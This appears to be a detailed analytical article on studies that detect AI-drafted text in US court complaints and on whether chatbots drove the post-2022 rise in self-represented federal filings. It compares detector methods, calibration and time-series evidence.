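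### How the figure was misreported

Gizmodo's *Random People Armed with AI and No Lawyer* reported that "18 percent of pro se filings now contain" AI-generated text. This is the most common mistake about the study. The 18% includes lawyers' complaints and leaves out every filing that isn't a complaint. Gizmodo also presented the number as a result for the period "since the rollout of widely available LLMs", but the rate for that whole period is closer to 8%.

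Georgetown Law's critique goes further. It attributes the whole sample to self-represented litigants (SRLs) and inserts "[in SRL federal filings]" when quoting Shah and Levy's sentence about the rise from 1.0% to 18.0%. Bracketed additions normally clarify what the context already implies, but this one contradicts the paper, which describes the sample as "either pro se or represented". The critique also dates ChatGPT's release to 2023 instead of November 2022. It came out on 8 July 2026, and Georgetown Law revised the page on 16 July without fixing either mistake.

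Other outlets had the right numbers but presented them in a way that could lead readers to the same misreading. The Decoder opened with the near-doubling of lawsuits filed without a lawyer, followed immediately by "One in five complaints now contains AI-generated text," though it listed all four yearly rates correctly further down. Kim described the sample as random court documents but introduced the test as a way to find out whether AI was behind the increase in lawsuits by people without lawyers. Law360 Pulse presented the figure as evidence about pro se filings, then correctly described the sample as federal civil complaints in the next sentence.

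The paper makes the mistake easy. Its title is about access to justice, and its abstract reports two findings about pro se cases, then moves to "a random sample of 1,600 complaints" without mentioning that lawyers wrote some of them. That appears only in the body of the paper. The pro se share of cases in FY2025 (16.8%) is also, by coincidence, close to the flagged share of complaints in early 2026 (18%). This probably adds to the confusion, since readers could think the two percentages describe the same lawsuits.

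The misreading matters most when someone uses the 18% in another calculation. Multiplying it by the 41,490 pro se cases of FY2025 gives an unreasonable estimate of about 7,500 AI-assisted pro se complaints. The percentage comes from a mixed group of complaints filed after that year ended, and the case count includes lawsuits in which a lawyer wrote the complaint and only the defendant had no lawyer.

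404 Media and the technology site TechSpot both correctly described the sample as complaints in general. Both also reported the share for 2026 as "more than 18%", a small error that comes from the paper's abstract. The body of the paper gives 18.0%, which is exactly 36 of 200 complaints. One more flag would have raised the share to 18.5% and the total since 2023 from 66 to 67.

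## What do other ways of detecting AI text in complaints find?

Shah and Levy didn't publish a separate rate for people without lawyers, and they didn't measure how much AI text Pangram misses in legal writing. Two other studies each address one of these gaps. Cohen-Sasson tested only complaints from people without lawyers, using a simple text score instead of a commercial detector. Stanford researchers tested detectors on court filings that contained fake citations and so were almost certainly written with a chatbot's help.

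### A score from three features of the text

Cohen-Sasson's 12,842 complaints date from FY2018 to FY2025 and come from civil rights cases and "other statutory" cases, a category that covers claims under a wide range of federal laws. Together the two categories make up about 37% of non-prisoner filings. Cohen-Sasson chose them because the pro se share had risen especially sharply in both, so AI text may be more common there than in pro se complaints generally.

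The score combines three features that earlier research had linked to AI writing. One is the standard deviation of sentence length, which measures how much the length varies. Chatbots tend to vary it less than people do. Sentences of 19, 20 and 21 words have a standard deviation of about 1 word, while sentences of 5, 15 and 40 words have the same average length but a standard deviation of about 15.

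Another feature is the density of words that chatbots use unusually often. In other kinds of writing, the best-known example is "delve".

The last is lexical diversity, meaning how rarely a text repeats its words. Dividing the number of different words by the total number would be unfair to long complaints, because any long text repeats common words. Cohen-Sasson therefore used a moving average:

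MATTR = Σ (*Vᵢ* / *w*) / (*N* − *w* + 1)

Here *N* is the number of words in the complaint, *w* is the window size, such as 50 words, and *Vᵢ* is the number of different words in the window that starts at word *i*. A 50-word window with 40 different words has a ratio of 0.8. The calculation moves the window one word at a time and averages all the ratios.

Cohen-Sasson then ranked each complaint on each feature, giving higher ranks to writing that looked more like AI, and flagged a complaint if its combined score was above 2.25. The paper calls the score an average of the three ranks, but the threshold only makes sense for their sum. On a scale from 0 to 1, three ranks at the 75th percentile add up to 2.25. A complaint with ranks of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 would be flagged, while one with 0.95, 0.95 and 0.3 would fall just short.

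Some people wrote like this before ChatGPT existed. If the three ranks were independent, about 7% of the older complaints would score above 2.25 by chance (0.75³/6). To account for this, Cohen-Sasson calculated the net increase by subtracting the share of complaints above the threshold before ChatGPT's release from the share above it afterwards.

The net increase was 13.9 percentage points for complaints that people drafted freely, 4.3 points for those they wrote on a court's fill-in form, and 9.8 points for both kinds together. Cohen-Sasson expected the gap because a form leaves less room to paste in a chatbot's prose, and its printed wording can hide signs of AI in what the plaintiff adds. The form complaints serve as a rough control group, though some of their writers presumably used AI too.

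### Why the net increase isn't the share of AI complaints

Let *t* be the true share of complaints with AI drafting after ChatGPT's release. Let *h* be the share of those that score above 2.25, and *b* the share of human-written complaints that do. Subtracting *b* from the flagged share, as given by the earlier formula for a detector's mistakes, leaves

net increase = *t* × (*h* − *b*).

The net increase equals the true share only if the score catches every AI complaint and never flags a human one. If it catches 60% of AI complaints (*h*) and flags 7% of human ones, a net increase of 13.9 points means about 26% of the freely drafted complaints had AI drafting (0.139/0.53). The 60% is made up, because Cohen-Sasson had no set of complaints known to be AI-written for measuring *h*. A lower *h* for form complaints could also explain much of their smaller increase, even if people used AI for them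 just as often.

The subtraction also assumes that *b* stayed the same, which could be wrong if different people began to file. Among pro se cases in general, the share with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% after it, so the newer plaintiffs were probably somewhat better off. If they were also more practised writers, more of them might score above 2.25 without any help, and the net increase would overstate AI use.

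### Four checks on the score

Cohen-Sasson ran four checks on the score. One compared the flagged share in each quarter with estimates of ChatGPT's weekly users and with Google searches for "AI". The correlations were 0.936 and 0.944, where 1 means the quarters rank in the same order in both series. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because they cover only 11 or 12 quarters and anything that rose steadily over those three years would have a similar correlation.

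In the second check, all three features moved in the expected direction. In freely drafted complaints, sentence-length variation fell by 5.8%, the density of AI-typical words rose by 5.8%, and lexical diversity rose by 1.0%. These average changes are small, as expected if most complaints still had no AI drafting. They could also come from people picking up new writing habits.

The third check counted complaints that were in the top quarter on all three features at once. If the features were unrelated, 1.56% of complaints would qualify (0.25³). Before ChatGPT, 2.08% did, or 1.33 times as many. Afterwards 8.31% did, which was 2.60 times as many as expected from how common each feature had become on its own. These figures imply that each feature had spread only from 25% of complaints to about 32%, while the combination had become four times as common. This result is harder to explain away than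 the first two because a chatbot would make the three features appear together, while a gradual drift in how people write would raise all three, but not necessarily in the same complaints.

Finally, Cohen-Sasson varied the threshold and found a net increase for freely drafted complaints of 15.4 points at 2.00 and 10.3 points at 2.50. The increase appears at both thresholds, but is about 50% larger at the lower one.

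### More citations, but also more dismissals

Cohen-Sasson also compared the flagged complaints with unflagged ones filed after ChatGPT's release. These comparisons cover only freely drafted complaints and use the raw flags, with no baseline subtracted. If the baseline was about 7%, people would have written roughly a third of the flagged complaints without AI, and the unflagged group would contain some AI complaints that the score missed. Such mixing usually makes differences between the groups look smaller than they are.

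Flagged complaints had a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words, against 4.40 in unflagged ones and 3.98 in complaints from before ChatGPT. In a 3,000-word complaint, that is about 18 citations instead of 13 or 12. Having many citations doesn't seem to raise a document's score, because among form complaints the flagged ones had fewer (4.44 against 5.79). Invented cases count the same as real ones, so the citation rate doesn't measure accuracy.

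People who appeared to be suing for the first time filed 79.4% of the flagged complaints and 70.2% of the unflagged ones. "First time" means that the plaintiff's name hadn't appeared earlier in the collection. Many of these people could have sued before, because the collection includes only complaints that somebody had uploaded from two groups of cases. This error should make the difference look smaller than it is, since flagged complaints tend to be newer and their writers had more years in which to appear earlier. The result is evidence against the idea that a small number of habitual litigants used chatbots to produce most of the AI text.

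Cohen-Sasson found no clear link between flags and fee waivers, which appeared in 27.3% of flagged cases and 24.4% of unflagged ones. Plaintiffs whose names software classified as female filed 19.7% of the flagged complaints and 15.0% of the others. The difference was borderline statistically significant.

Flagged complaints were better documented but did worse in court. Among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of those with flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others, not counting settlements and cases that plaintiffs dropped voluntarily. Flagged cases also ended earlier, with 47.8% over before the defendant answered, compared with 39.0% of unflagged cases. Plaintiffs won too rarely to compare the two groups. The percentages imply that they won 3 of 47 judgments in flagged cases and 28 of 333 in unflagged ones.

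Part of the difference in dismissals may come from right-censoring. The flagged share rose over time, so flagged cases are newer on average, and those that had already ended were the ones that ended quickly. Many cases that end quickly are dismissed. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges the problem but didn't remove it in this comparison. A fixed window, like the 180 days that Shah and Levy used, would give a fairer test.

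Even a fair test would compare different people with different claims. Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI may add citations and polish without improving the underlying case, but people with weak claims may also be more likely to need a chatbot because they couldn't interest a lawyer. For a plaintiff, the relevant comparison is with the complaint they would have written alone. Dan Ho, a Stanford law professor and co-author of the Stanford study, made that comparison when he told reporters that AI could improve complaints "relative to not having much access to legal knowledge at all," according to Focal News.

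### Using fake citations to test detectors

Researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and its Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab collected complaints from four state courts and tried to measure the AI text in them. Their study, *Detection Objection*, came out in November 2026, and they summarized it in Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*.

The researchers first had to find out whether detectors work on legal documents. To measure how often detectors miss AI text, they needed filings known to contain it, but litigants rarely disclose that they used a chatbot. Researchers can generate their own examples, but these may not look much like a complaint that a real plaintiff has prompted, edited and pasted together.

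The Stanford researchers instead used hallucinations as a sign of AI text. When a filing cites several court decisions that don't exist, a chatbot is by far the most likely source. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has kept a public database of such incidents since April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) describes it as a record of legal decisions in cases where generative AI produced fake citations or other invented content. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the database contained more than 2,000 decisions worldwide, most involving people who represented themselves.

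Each entry gives the court, the date, who used AI, which tool they used, what was wrong and how the court responded. For example, Charlotin lists a Maryland federal case from January 2026 in which a lawyer's filings had one fabricated case, one fabricated exhibit and four misrepresented exhibits. The entry gives the AI tool as "implied", meaning that AI use was inferred from the errors. That inference is usually safe, though a few entries could be wrong.

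The Stanford researchers combined filings from the database with control documents to make a benchmark called PhantomDocket. It includes nearly 1,000 filings in which judges had found fake citations, according to Focal News.

Existing detectors did badly. According to Stanford HAI, Pangram and EditLens, a method published by Pangram's researchers, either failed to detect the AI text automatically or needed extensive tuning. Depending on its settings, one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same set of 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County.

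Such a wide range is possible because legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and a lot of boilerplate, which gives a detector less evidence to use. If most complaints get similar, middling scores, a small change in the threshold can determine whether the detector flags nearly all of them or very few. Pangram's thresholds mattered far less in Jabarian and Imas's earlier benchmark, which had no legal text. The finding partly supports Georgetown Law's critique, which warned that detectors' weaknesses were especially important because Shah and Levy's first recommendation was to repeat their study with state court data.

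### How ScoreMix turns scores into a share

The researchers' solution, ScoreMix, estimates what share of filings are more similar to those with hallucinations than to those written before ChatGPT. It doesn't rely on any one threshold being right.

The basic idea works like the correction for a detector's two error rates, except that real legal filings supply the rates. Suppose a strict setting flags 40% of the filings with hallucinations, 2% of the filings from before ChatGPT and 15.3% of new complaints. Then the share of new complaints with AI text is

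(0.153 − 0.02) / (0.40 − 0.02) = 0.35.

Now suppose a loose setting flags 90% of the filings with hallucinations, 30% of the old ones and 51% of new complaints. The result is (0.51 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), which is also 0.35. The raw results were 15.3% and 51%, but calibration gives the same estimate for both settings. These numbers are invented, and ScoreMix may use the scores in a more complex way, but the example shows how a detector whose raw results vary widely can still produce a usable estimate.

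The calibration depends on the hallucinated filings being typical of AI-assisted ones, which they may not be. People who didn't check their citations may also have pasted in more unedited text than careful users would. If careful users' complaints look less like the hallucinated filings, the method will miss some of them. Stanford HAI calls the estimates conservative. Fake citations also tend to be found in motions and briefs, which argue about the law, while complaints mostly describe events.

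Another possible problem is that a method trained on filings from Charlotin's database might partly recognise amateur legal writing instead of AI, since most of the people in the database had no lawyer. This would push the estimates up. Well-chosen controls can prevent it, and the results suggest that it wasn't serious, because the study found almost no signs of AI in 2022, when people also sued without lawyers.

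### Over a third of complaints in Santa Clara

By 2026, more than a third of the Santa Clara complaints that the Stanford researchers examined had signs of AI-assisted drafting. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reported the same for San Francisco, and that both figures exclude debt collection cases. Companies file these in bulk, often from templates, so including them would probably lower the shares.

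Among people without lawyers in Santa Clara, the share rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, according to Cedar News' *More people use AI in court filings, new research from Stanford shows* (2026). The attorneys' share was about a third.

These figures imply that attorneys filed most of the complaints with signs of AI, which the headlines about self-represented litigants don't mention. If the overall share of complaints with signs of AI was only slightly above the attorneys' share, people without lawyers must have filed a small part of all complaints. For example, if the overall share was 36% and the attorneys' was 33%, people without lawyers filed about 8% of all complaints, and attorneys filed roughly five out of six of those with signs of AI. Even if the overall share was as high as 40%, attorneys filed about two-thirds of the complaints with signs of AI.

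### Comparing the three designs

| | Shah and Levy | Cohen-Sasson | Stanford HAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Federal district courts | Federal district courts | Four state courts, including Santa Clara and San Francisco |
| Who filed | Lawyers and pro se plaintiffs | Pro se plaintiffs in two groups of cases | Lawyers and self-represented plaintiffs, without debt collection |
| Years | 2019 to early 2026 | FY2018 to FY2025 | 2022 to 2026 |
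| Method | Pangram, with any positive score counted | Sentence length, AI-typical words and lexical diversity | AI detectors, adjusted with ScoreMix |
| Calibration | None, but 800 older complaints tested for false positives | Baseline from before ChatGPT subtracted | Filings with hallucinations and filings from before ChatGPT |
| Main result | 18% in early 2026 | Net increase of 13.9 points in freely drafted complaints, 4.3 in form complaints | Over a third in Santa Clara in 2026, and 72% for people without lawyers |

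The 13.9% for pro se plaintiffs in the last row and the 18% for plaintiffs in general cover different periods, so they don't show that pro se plaintiffs use AI less. The 13.9% is an average over almost three years ending in September 2025, while the 18% is from a few weeks in early 2026, when AI text was much more common. Shah and Levy's complaints from 2023 to 2025 allow a fairer comparison. Pangram flagged 30 of those 600, or 5%, about half of Cohen-Sasson's 9.8 points for freely drafted and form complaints together.

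That gap could mean that pro se plaintiffs used AI more than lawyers did, as the Santa Clara results suggest. It could also mean that Cohen-Sasson's score detects more AI text than Pangram does, or that the two groups of cases Cohen-Sasson picked have unusually high AI use. The published results don't show which of these explanations apply.

The methods also detect different kinds of AI use. Pangram can flag a complaint because of one AI-written paragraph, which would barely change Cohen-Sasson's score for a 20-page document. A plaintiff who asks a chatbot to smooth out every sentence might raise that score a lot without Pangram flagging the complaint. ScoreMix relies on resemblance to filings with fake citations, and a lightly edited complaint may not resemble them.

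Despite these differences, all three studies found more AI-like text in complaints from recent years than in those from before ChatGPT. Cohen-Sasson's method is the most independent of the three because it doesn't use a trained detector, so a fault in Pangram can't explain the rise Cohen-Sasson found.

### What does the Stanford result mean for the 18%?

The range from 10% to 98% doesn't mean the true federal figure could be anywhere in between. A setting loose enough to flag 98% of new complaints would almost certainly flag many old ones too, and Shah and Levy's setting flagged only one in 800 old complaints.

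The Stanford tests raise more concern about missed AI text than about false positives. If Pangram needs extensive tuning to recognise AI text in court filings, its miss rate in complaints is probably much higher than the 0.5% to 3.8% that Shah and Levy quote, which would make the 18% too low. The summary of the Stanford study doesn't give a miss rate to use in the formula, and the study may have used a different version and settings of Pangram than Shah and Levy did.

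As a rough check, suppose that 10% of Shah and Levy's 200 complaints from early 2026 were pro se, and that federal plaintiffs used AI as often as those in Santa Clara. About 37% of the complaints would then have contained AI text (0.10 × 72% + 0.90 × 33%). Pangram would have had to miss about half of those to arrive at 18%.

But federal plaintiffs may simply have used AI less than people in Silicon Valley, and the Santa Clara figure for 2026 probably includes complaints from later in the year, when more people were using AI. Federal complaints must also meet a stricter standard, which might make lawyers more cautious. Cohen-Sasson's results by region are another reason not to assume that the Santa Clara rates apply elsewhere. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, had one of the lowest flagged shares of any federal circuit, at 14.9%, while the Tenth Circuit,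 in the Rocky Mountains and the plains, had the highest, at 33.3%. Those shares are for freely drafted pro se complaints, without the baseline subtracted.

Researchers could settle much of this with existing data. Running Pangram on PhantomDocket with Shah and Levy's settings would show how often their rule misses AI text in real filings. Applying ScoreMix to their 1,600 complaints would give a federal estimate directly comparable with the one for Santa Clara.

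## Does the rise begin with ChatGPT's release?

The rise began around the time of ChatGPT's release. The yearly number of pro se cases passed its pre-pandemic level in FY2023, which began two months before the release. But more than half of the increase since FY2022 came in FY2025, which began 22 months after the release.

### How the study dates the rise

On several charts, Shah and Levy mark the releases of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, a stronger model, in March 2023. In their view, GPT-4 in particular let anyone generate passable legal documents. They cite research in which it scored about 297 on a simulated bar exam, enough to pass in every US jurisdiction.

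The authors then compare the years before and after. They don't test statistically whether the trend changes at either date, and say that readers can judge this from the charts. A formal test would fit the data twice, once with a single trend and once with a change at the chosen date, and check whether the second fit is better by more than chance would explain. With yearly data and only three fiscal years after FY2022, such a test would have had little data to use.

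Yearly counts can't separate the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 either, because both happened during FY2023, the first two months into the year and the second at least five. The Integrated Database (IDB) has the filing date of every case, so the study could have plotted filings by month, as it did for the share of cases that ended within 180 days.

### Which years count as "before"?

The study's "before" period changes from one analysis to the next.

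| "Before" period | Used for |
|---|---|
| FY2005 to FY2022 | Average number of pro se cases, and each state's highest earlier count |
| FY2008 to FY2022 | Each district court's highest earlier count |
| FY2015 to FY2022 | Pro se plaintiffs and defendants, and pro se shares by type of case |
| FY2015 to FY2019 | How long cases take |
| First quarter of 2017 to third quarter of 2022 | Docket entries |
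| 2019 to 2022 | The AI-text test |

In one footnote, the "usual" window is FY2015 to FY2023, which would put ten months of ChatGPT use in the "before" period. No analysis seems to use that window, so the footnote is probably a mistake.

The choice of starting year matters mainly because of the pandemic. Pro se filings fell 17% from FY2019 to FY2020 and stayed low through FY2022. Those three years are a sixth of the longest window but more than a third of the one that starts in FY2015. The authors exclude them only when measuring how long cases take, because they think the pandemic had less effect on their other measures. But a drop in filings also lowers any "before" figure that depends on the number of cases, including docket entries per court.

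The size of the increase depends on the baseline. The FY2025 count of 41,490 pro se cases was 61% above the FY2019 count, 79% above the FY2005 to FY2022 average, and 98% above the FY2021 count.

### The rise year by year

The counts below come from Table C-13 and exclude prisoners' cases and Northern Florida. The last column gives the share of each calendar year's complaints that the detector flagged as containing AI text.

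| Fiscal year | Pro se cases | Represented cases | Pro se share | Flagged complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 25,710 | 212,787 | 10.8% | at most 0.5% |
| 2020 | 21,278 | 188,871 | 10.1% | at most 0.5% |
| 2021 | 20,932 | 191,283 | 9.9% | at most 0.5% |
| 2022 | 22,322 | 170,018 | 11.6% | at most 0.5% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 213,506 | 11.4% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 185,687 | 14.5% | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 205,890 | 16.8% | 10.5% |

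The pro se share stayed flat in FY2023 because represented cases rose by 26% while pro se cases rose by 23%. Three districts (New Jersey, Southern Florida and Northern Illinois) supplied 80% of the additional represented cases, which suggests mass litigation. Total civil filings in New Jersey rose 136% in a year, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts––Civil Cases Commenced, Terminated, and Pending*, and at the end of that year the district had 12% of all pending federal civil cases.

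Represented cases fell by 13% in FY2024, and this drop accounts for about half of that year's jump in the pro se share. If represented cases had stayed at their FY2023 level, the share would have risen to only 12.8% instead of 14.5%.

Holding lawyers' filings at 193,000 cases a year, their average from FY2005 to FY2022, removes these swings. The pro se share would then have risen every year, from 10.4% in FY2022 to 12.4% in FY2023, 14.0% in FY2024 and 17.7% in FY2025. In the IDB series, which excludes multidistrict litigation, the share also rose slightly in FY2023, from 14.1% to 14.9%.

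The number of pro se cases is therefore a better guide to the timing than their share. But the FY2023 increase of 5,048 cases was partly a recovery from the pandemic. About two thirds of it, 3,388 cases, only brought the count back to its FY2019 level, and the FY2023 total was just 2% above the 26,859 pro se cases of FY2012. The count first rose far above earlier levels in FY2024, and the largest increase, of 10,012 cases, came in FY2025.

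Docket activity rose later still, mainly in 2025.

### A steeper slope, but no clear jump

Cohen-Sasson tested the timing more formally with an interrupted time series. This method fits a trend to the period before an event and estimates how the data depart from it afterwards. The departure can be an immediate jump, a change in slope, or both. The standard equation is

*yₜ* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × *Aₜ* + *d* × *Aₜ* × (*t* − *r*) + *eₜ*

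Here *yₜ* is the pro se share in quarter *t*, and *r* is the quarter when the event happened. *Aₜ* is 0 before the event and 1 after it. The old trend is *a* + *b* × *t*, the jump is *c*, the change in slope is *d*, and *eₜ* is the variation the lines don't explain.

Cohen-Sasson tested whether the quarterly share of cases with a pro se plaintiff jumped at ChatGPT's release, using data from FY2008 to FY2025. The estimated jump was 1.09 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.171. If there had been no real jump, chance would have produced an estimate at least this large about 17% of the time, so the result isn't statistically significant. It doesn't rule out a jump either, because the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.5 to 2.6 points.

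The change in slope was much clearer. Before the release, the share rose by 0.078 points a year. Afterward, it rose by about 3 points a year, an increase of 0.729 points per quarter. Chance would produce a change that large less than 0.1% of the time. Over ten quarters, the extra slope adds 7.3 points and the estimated jump adds 1.1, which together come close to Cohen-Sasson's estimate that the share ended the period about eight points above the old trend. Controlling for the pandemic barely changed the slope result.

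The small jump may have happened before the release. The pro se share averaged 11.33% over the whole period before ChatGPT, but 13.06% in the last four quarters of that period. A trend line with an average of 11.33% and a slope of 0.078 points a year would reach only about 11.9% by those quarters. The share was therefore already about 1.2 points above its old trend before the release, which is roughly the size of the estimated jump.

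Cohen-Sasson also set the date of the change at November 2022 instead of estimating it from the data, and reports no results for other dates. A line that bends in early 2022 or in 2024 might fit just as well. Neighbouring quarters also tend to resemble each other, which can make p-values too small, and Cohen-Sasson doesn't mention correcting for this. The slope change is large enough that it would probably still be statistically significant after a correction, but its date is much less certain.

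The pattern also varied by type of case. In civil rights cases, the pro se share had been falling by 0.4 points a year and then rose by 4.7 points a year. In the "other statutory" category, both the jump and the change in slope were statistically significant.

### Does gradual adoption explain the delay?

Cohen-Sasson interprets the steeper slope as a sign of gradual adoption. In December 2022, few people would have thought of using a chatbot to write a lawsuit. If more people learned about it each month, filings would rise slowly at first and then faster, without a jump on any particular day. The flagged share of complaints followed this pattern.

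Shah and Levy explain the late rise in docket activity the same way, though they say elsewhere that chatbots had "the fastest adoption curve in the history of technology". Both statements can be true, because someone might use ChatGPT for recipes for two years before asking it about a lawsuit, and people must have a dispute before they can sue over it. General figures on chatbot use are therefore a poor guide to when an effect on the courts should appear.

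Vermont shows how a way of using AI can spread. From 2023, immigration applicants shared detailed online instructions for suing the government there over delayed applications, and Shah and Levy say these explicitly recommended using AI. The district had 52 pro se cases in FY2022, 305 in FY2023 and 1,122 in FY2024. In FY2024 it accounted for a fifth of the national increase. The only guide the study reproduces is a Reddit post from December 2024, whose writer had used Microsoft Copilot. Vermont's busiest year had ended by then, so the post doesn't show whether earlier applicants used AI.

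Gradual adoption fits almost any rise after 2022, so the timing of the rise does little to support it as an explanation. A jump in filings in 2023 would have counted as evidence for an effect of ChatGPT, and a jump in 2025 fits an effect that took time to spread. Other causes that grew over the same years would fit the dates equally well.

The rise may also have sped up during FY2025. The pro se plaintiff share reached 22.3% in the last quarter, which implies an average of about 18.7% for the other three. Georgetown Law's critique quotes a federal court staff attorney in Minnesota who told the New York Times that non-prisoner filings rose by 50% "starting around March 2025". The U.S. Courts table fits this account, with 443 pro se cases in Minnesota in FY2025, up 41% from the year before. Gradual adoption alone doesn't explain such a sharp rise there in a particular month, though one person's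 recollection isn't enough to date the change precisely.

### How steady was the share before ChatGPT?

Shah and Levy's argument for a break in the pro se rate depends on the rate having been stable beforehand. Their main source for that stability is Gough and Taylor Poppe's 2020 study, *Unchanging Rates of Pro Se Litigation in Federal Court*. Shah and Levy say the rate it found was "notably unperturbed by the Great Recession".

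Georgetown Law's critique disputes this, saying that the study's own data show pro se filings rising 42% from 2008 to 2012 and growing from 10% to 14% of the docket. The critique doesn't say which of the study's two series it used.

The official counts show a smaller rise. U.S. Courts recorded 20,192 non-prisoner pro se cases in FY2008, or 9.5% of the total. The share then rose every year, reaching 12.0% in FY2012, when there were 26,859 such cases. Over that period, the number of cases grew by 33% and the share by 2.5 percentage points. Georgetown Law's higher figures probably come from the IDB.

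So "unperturbed" is too strong. Shah and Levy's list of district courts, which uses IDB data, also suggests a bulge after the recession. In 37 of its 90 districts, the highest pro se count before ChatGPT came between 2010 and 2013. If the peaks had been spread evenly over FY2008 to FY2022, 24 would have fallen in those four years.

But the earlier rise was slower, and it reversed. By U.S. Courts' count, the pro se share fell to 10.9% in FY2013 and 10.3% in FY2014. It rose by about 0.6 points a year from FY2008 to FY2012, compared with 1.7 points a year from FY2022 to FY2025. The difference is smaller if both periods use IDB data, with Georgetown Law's figures for the earlier one: 1.0 point a year against 1.9. The critique compares its own four-point rise with the six-point rise in C-13, but that comparison probably mixes the two series. By FY2025, only 14 districts had fewer pro se cases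 than at their earlier peak.

The critique also objects that filings were already climbing from 2021, before ChatGPT. Pro se cases did rise, from 20,932 in FY2021 to 22,322 in FY2022, but the FY2022 count was still 13% below that of FY2019, so this looks like a recovery from the pandemic. In the IDB, the pro se share was 14.09% in both FY2019 and FY2022, so it had returned to its pre-pandemic level just before ChatGPT's release.

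If pro se cases had continued the 2021 trend, growing by 1,390 a year, the courts would have received about 26,500 in FY2025, around 15,000 fewer than they did. Recovery could explain much of the increase in FY2023, so the objection weakens the evidence for an effect that year, but it does little to explain the FY2025 numbers.

### Were there enough AI-written complaints?

If AI drafting produced the extra pro se cases, there should be at least as many complaints with AI text as extra cases. No published study makes this comparison, but the available figures allow a rough one. The table's estimates are each year's flagged share multiplied by the total number of non-prisoner cases in C-13, again without Northern Florida. The range reflects only the sampling error in the flagged share.

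| Year | Estimated complaints with AI text | 95% range | Extra pro se cases, compared with FY2005–FY2022 average | Extra pro se cases, compared with FY2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,400 | 700 to 8,600 | 4,200 | 1,700 |
| 2024 | 7,600 | 3,700 to 15,300 | 8,300 | 5,800 |
| 2025 | 26,000 | 17,200 to 38,400 | 18,300 | 15,800 |

Measured against the long-run average, there were about 4,200 extra pro se cases in 2023, and the estimate of about 2,400 complaints with AI text covers only a little over half of them. Even if every one of those complaints had been an extra pro se case, AI drafting would leave about 1,800 extra cases unexplained. But the estimate is based on two flagged complaints, and its range easily includes 4,200. If the detector missed half of the complaints with AI text, the estimate would double to about 4,800. The shortfall also disappears if FY2019 is the baseline, because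 some of the 4,200 cases then count as a return to normal.

By 2025, the estimated number of complaints with AI text exceeds the number of extra cases by about 7,700. At least that many complaints with AI text would then have come from lawyers or from people who would have sued without a lawyer anyway. Part of this gap comes from combining calendar years with fiscal years, because FY2025 includes the last three months of 2024, when AI text was less common. Weighting the two years' flagged shares to account for this lowers the estimate to about 21,600.

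The estimated number of complaints with AI text grew about elevenfold from 2023 to 2025, while the number of extra cases above the long-run average grew about fourfold. The two would have grown at the same rate if AI text had appeared in every extra case and no others. AI text grew faster, which suggests that it was also spreading among people who would have filed anyway, though the 2023 estimate is too uncertain to say how much faster it grew.

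The comparison can't show that the complaints with AI text and the extra cases were the same lawsuits. Lawyers filed many of the flagged complaints, which came from an archive that isn't representative of the courts. In principle, the courts could have received 26,000 complaints with AI text in 2025 without any of them being an extra pro se case.

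## Is AI the cause of the rise in self-represented filings?

AI is probably part of the cause, but nobody has measured how large a part. To measure it, Shah and Levy needed a comparison group of people without chatbots, but everyone with internet access could use ChatGPT from the day it came out. They also had no detailed data on where people used chatbots most. They could only compare each court with its own past, so they call their paper descriptive and claim only that the rise is "difficult to rationalize without generative AI playing a role".

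The researchers have been less cautious elsewhere. The paper's conclusion calls the increase "technology-driven", and Shah told Law360 Pulse that the results were "overwhelmingly only really consistent with a general-purpose technology". Cohen-Sasson, whose own paper also disclaims a causal finding, told the same outlet that "it has to be something to do with the emergence of AI". Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts disagreed. Tashea thinks nobody has yet answered the important question of whether AI leads people to file cases they otherwise would not have.

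### "Simple" and "complex" cases

Shah and Levy's main argument is that filings rose most in the kinds of case where a chatbot should help most. They ranked 86 nature-of-suit codes by the share of cases filed pro se before ChatGPT, then split them at the case-weighted median so that each group held about half of all cases. They called the 48 codes with higher pro se shares "simple" and the other 38 "complex".

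The labels "simple" and "complex" are based on how often people filed without a lawyer, not on how hard the law is. Antitrust and racketeering suits therefore count as simple, while car accidents count as complex. Consumer credit, one of the study's main examples of a simple case type, barely qualifies. Its pro se share was 9.2%, the lowest in the simple group, and the highest share in the complex group was 9.0%, for naturalization applications.

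An appendix chart of the same split has 51 simple codes and 35 complex ones. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which might come from ranking the codes over different years. It probably matters little, because the codes just below the line contain few cases. The researchers also moved the line up and down, and the gap between the groups remained.

Averaged across the study's list of codes, the pro se share rose from about 23% before ChatGPT to 31% in FY2025 for simple cases, and from about 5% to 7% for complex ones. The study calls the rise "essentially absent" from specialist work like patents because the complex group rose by only about two percentage points, compared with about eight for the simple group.

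The pro se share rose by about a third in both groups, though. Any change that increased pro se filing by the same proportion everywhere would add more percentage points where the share was already high. But roughly half of the complex group's rise came from one court, Vermont, so the increase elsewhere does seem to be proportionally larger for simple cases.

### What the model can and can't show

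The study's home-production model has a similar limitation. It assumes that a chatbot lowers a lawyer's value to a potential client, *V*, by an amount *a*. People hire a lawyer only if that value is at least the price, *p*, so the pro se share rises from *F*(*p*) to *F*(*p* + *a*), where *F* is the distribution of *V*.

How much the pro se share rises depends on how many people were close to the dividing line. That number can't be worked out from the share alone, so the model needs an assumption about how *V* varies between people. If *V* follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, and *a* is a quarter of a standard deviation, the pro se share rises from 23% to 31% in simple cases and from 5% to between 8% and 9% in complex ones. So a chatbot that helped equally with every kind of case could produce a pattern much like the real one.

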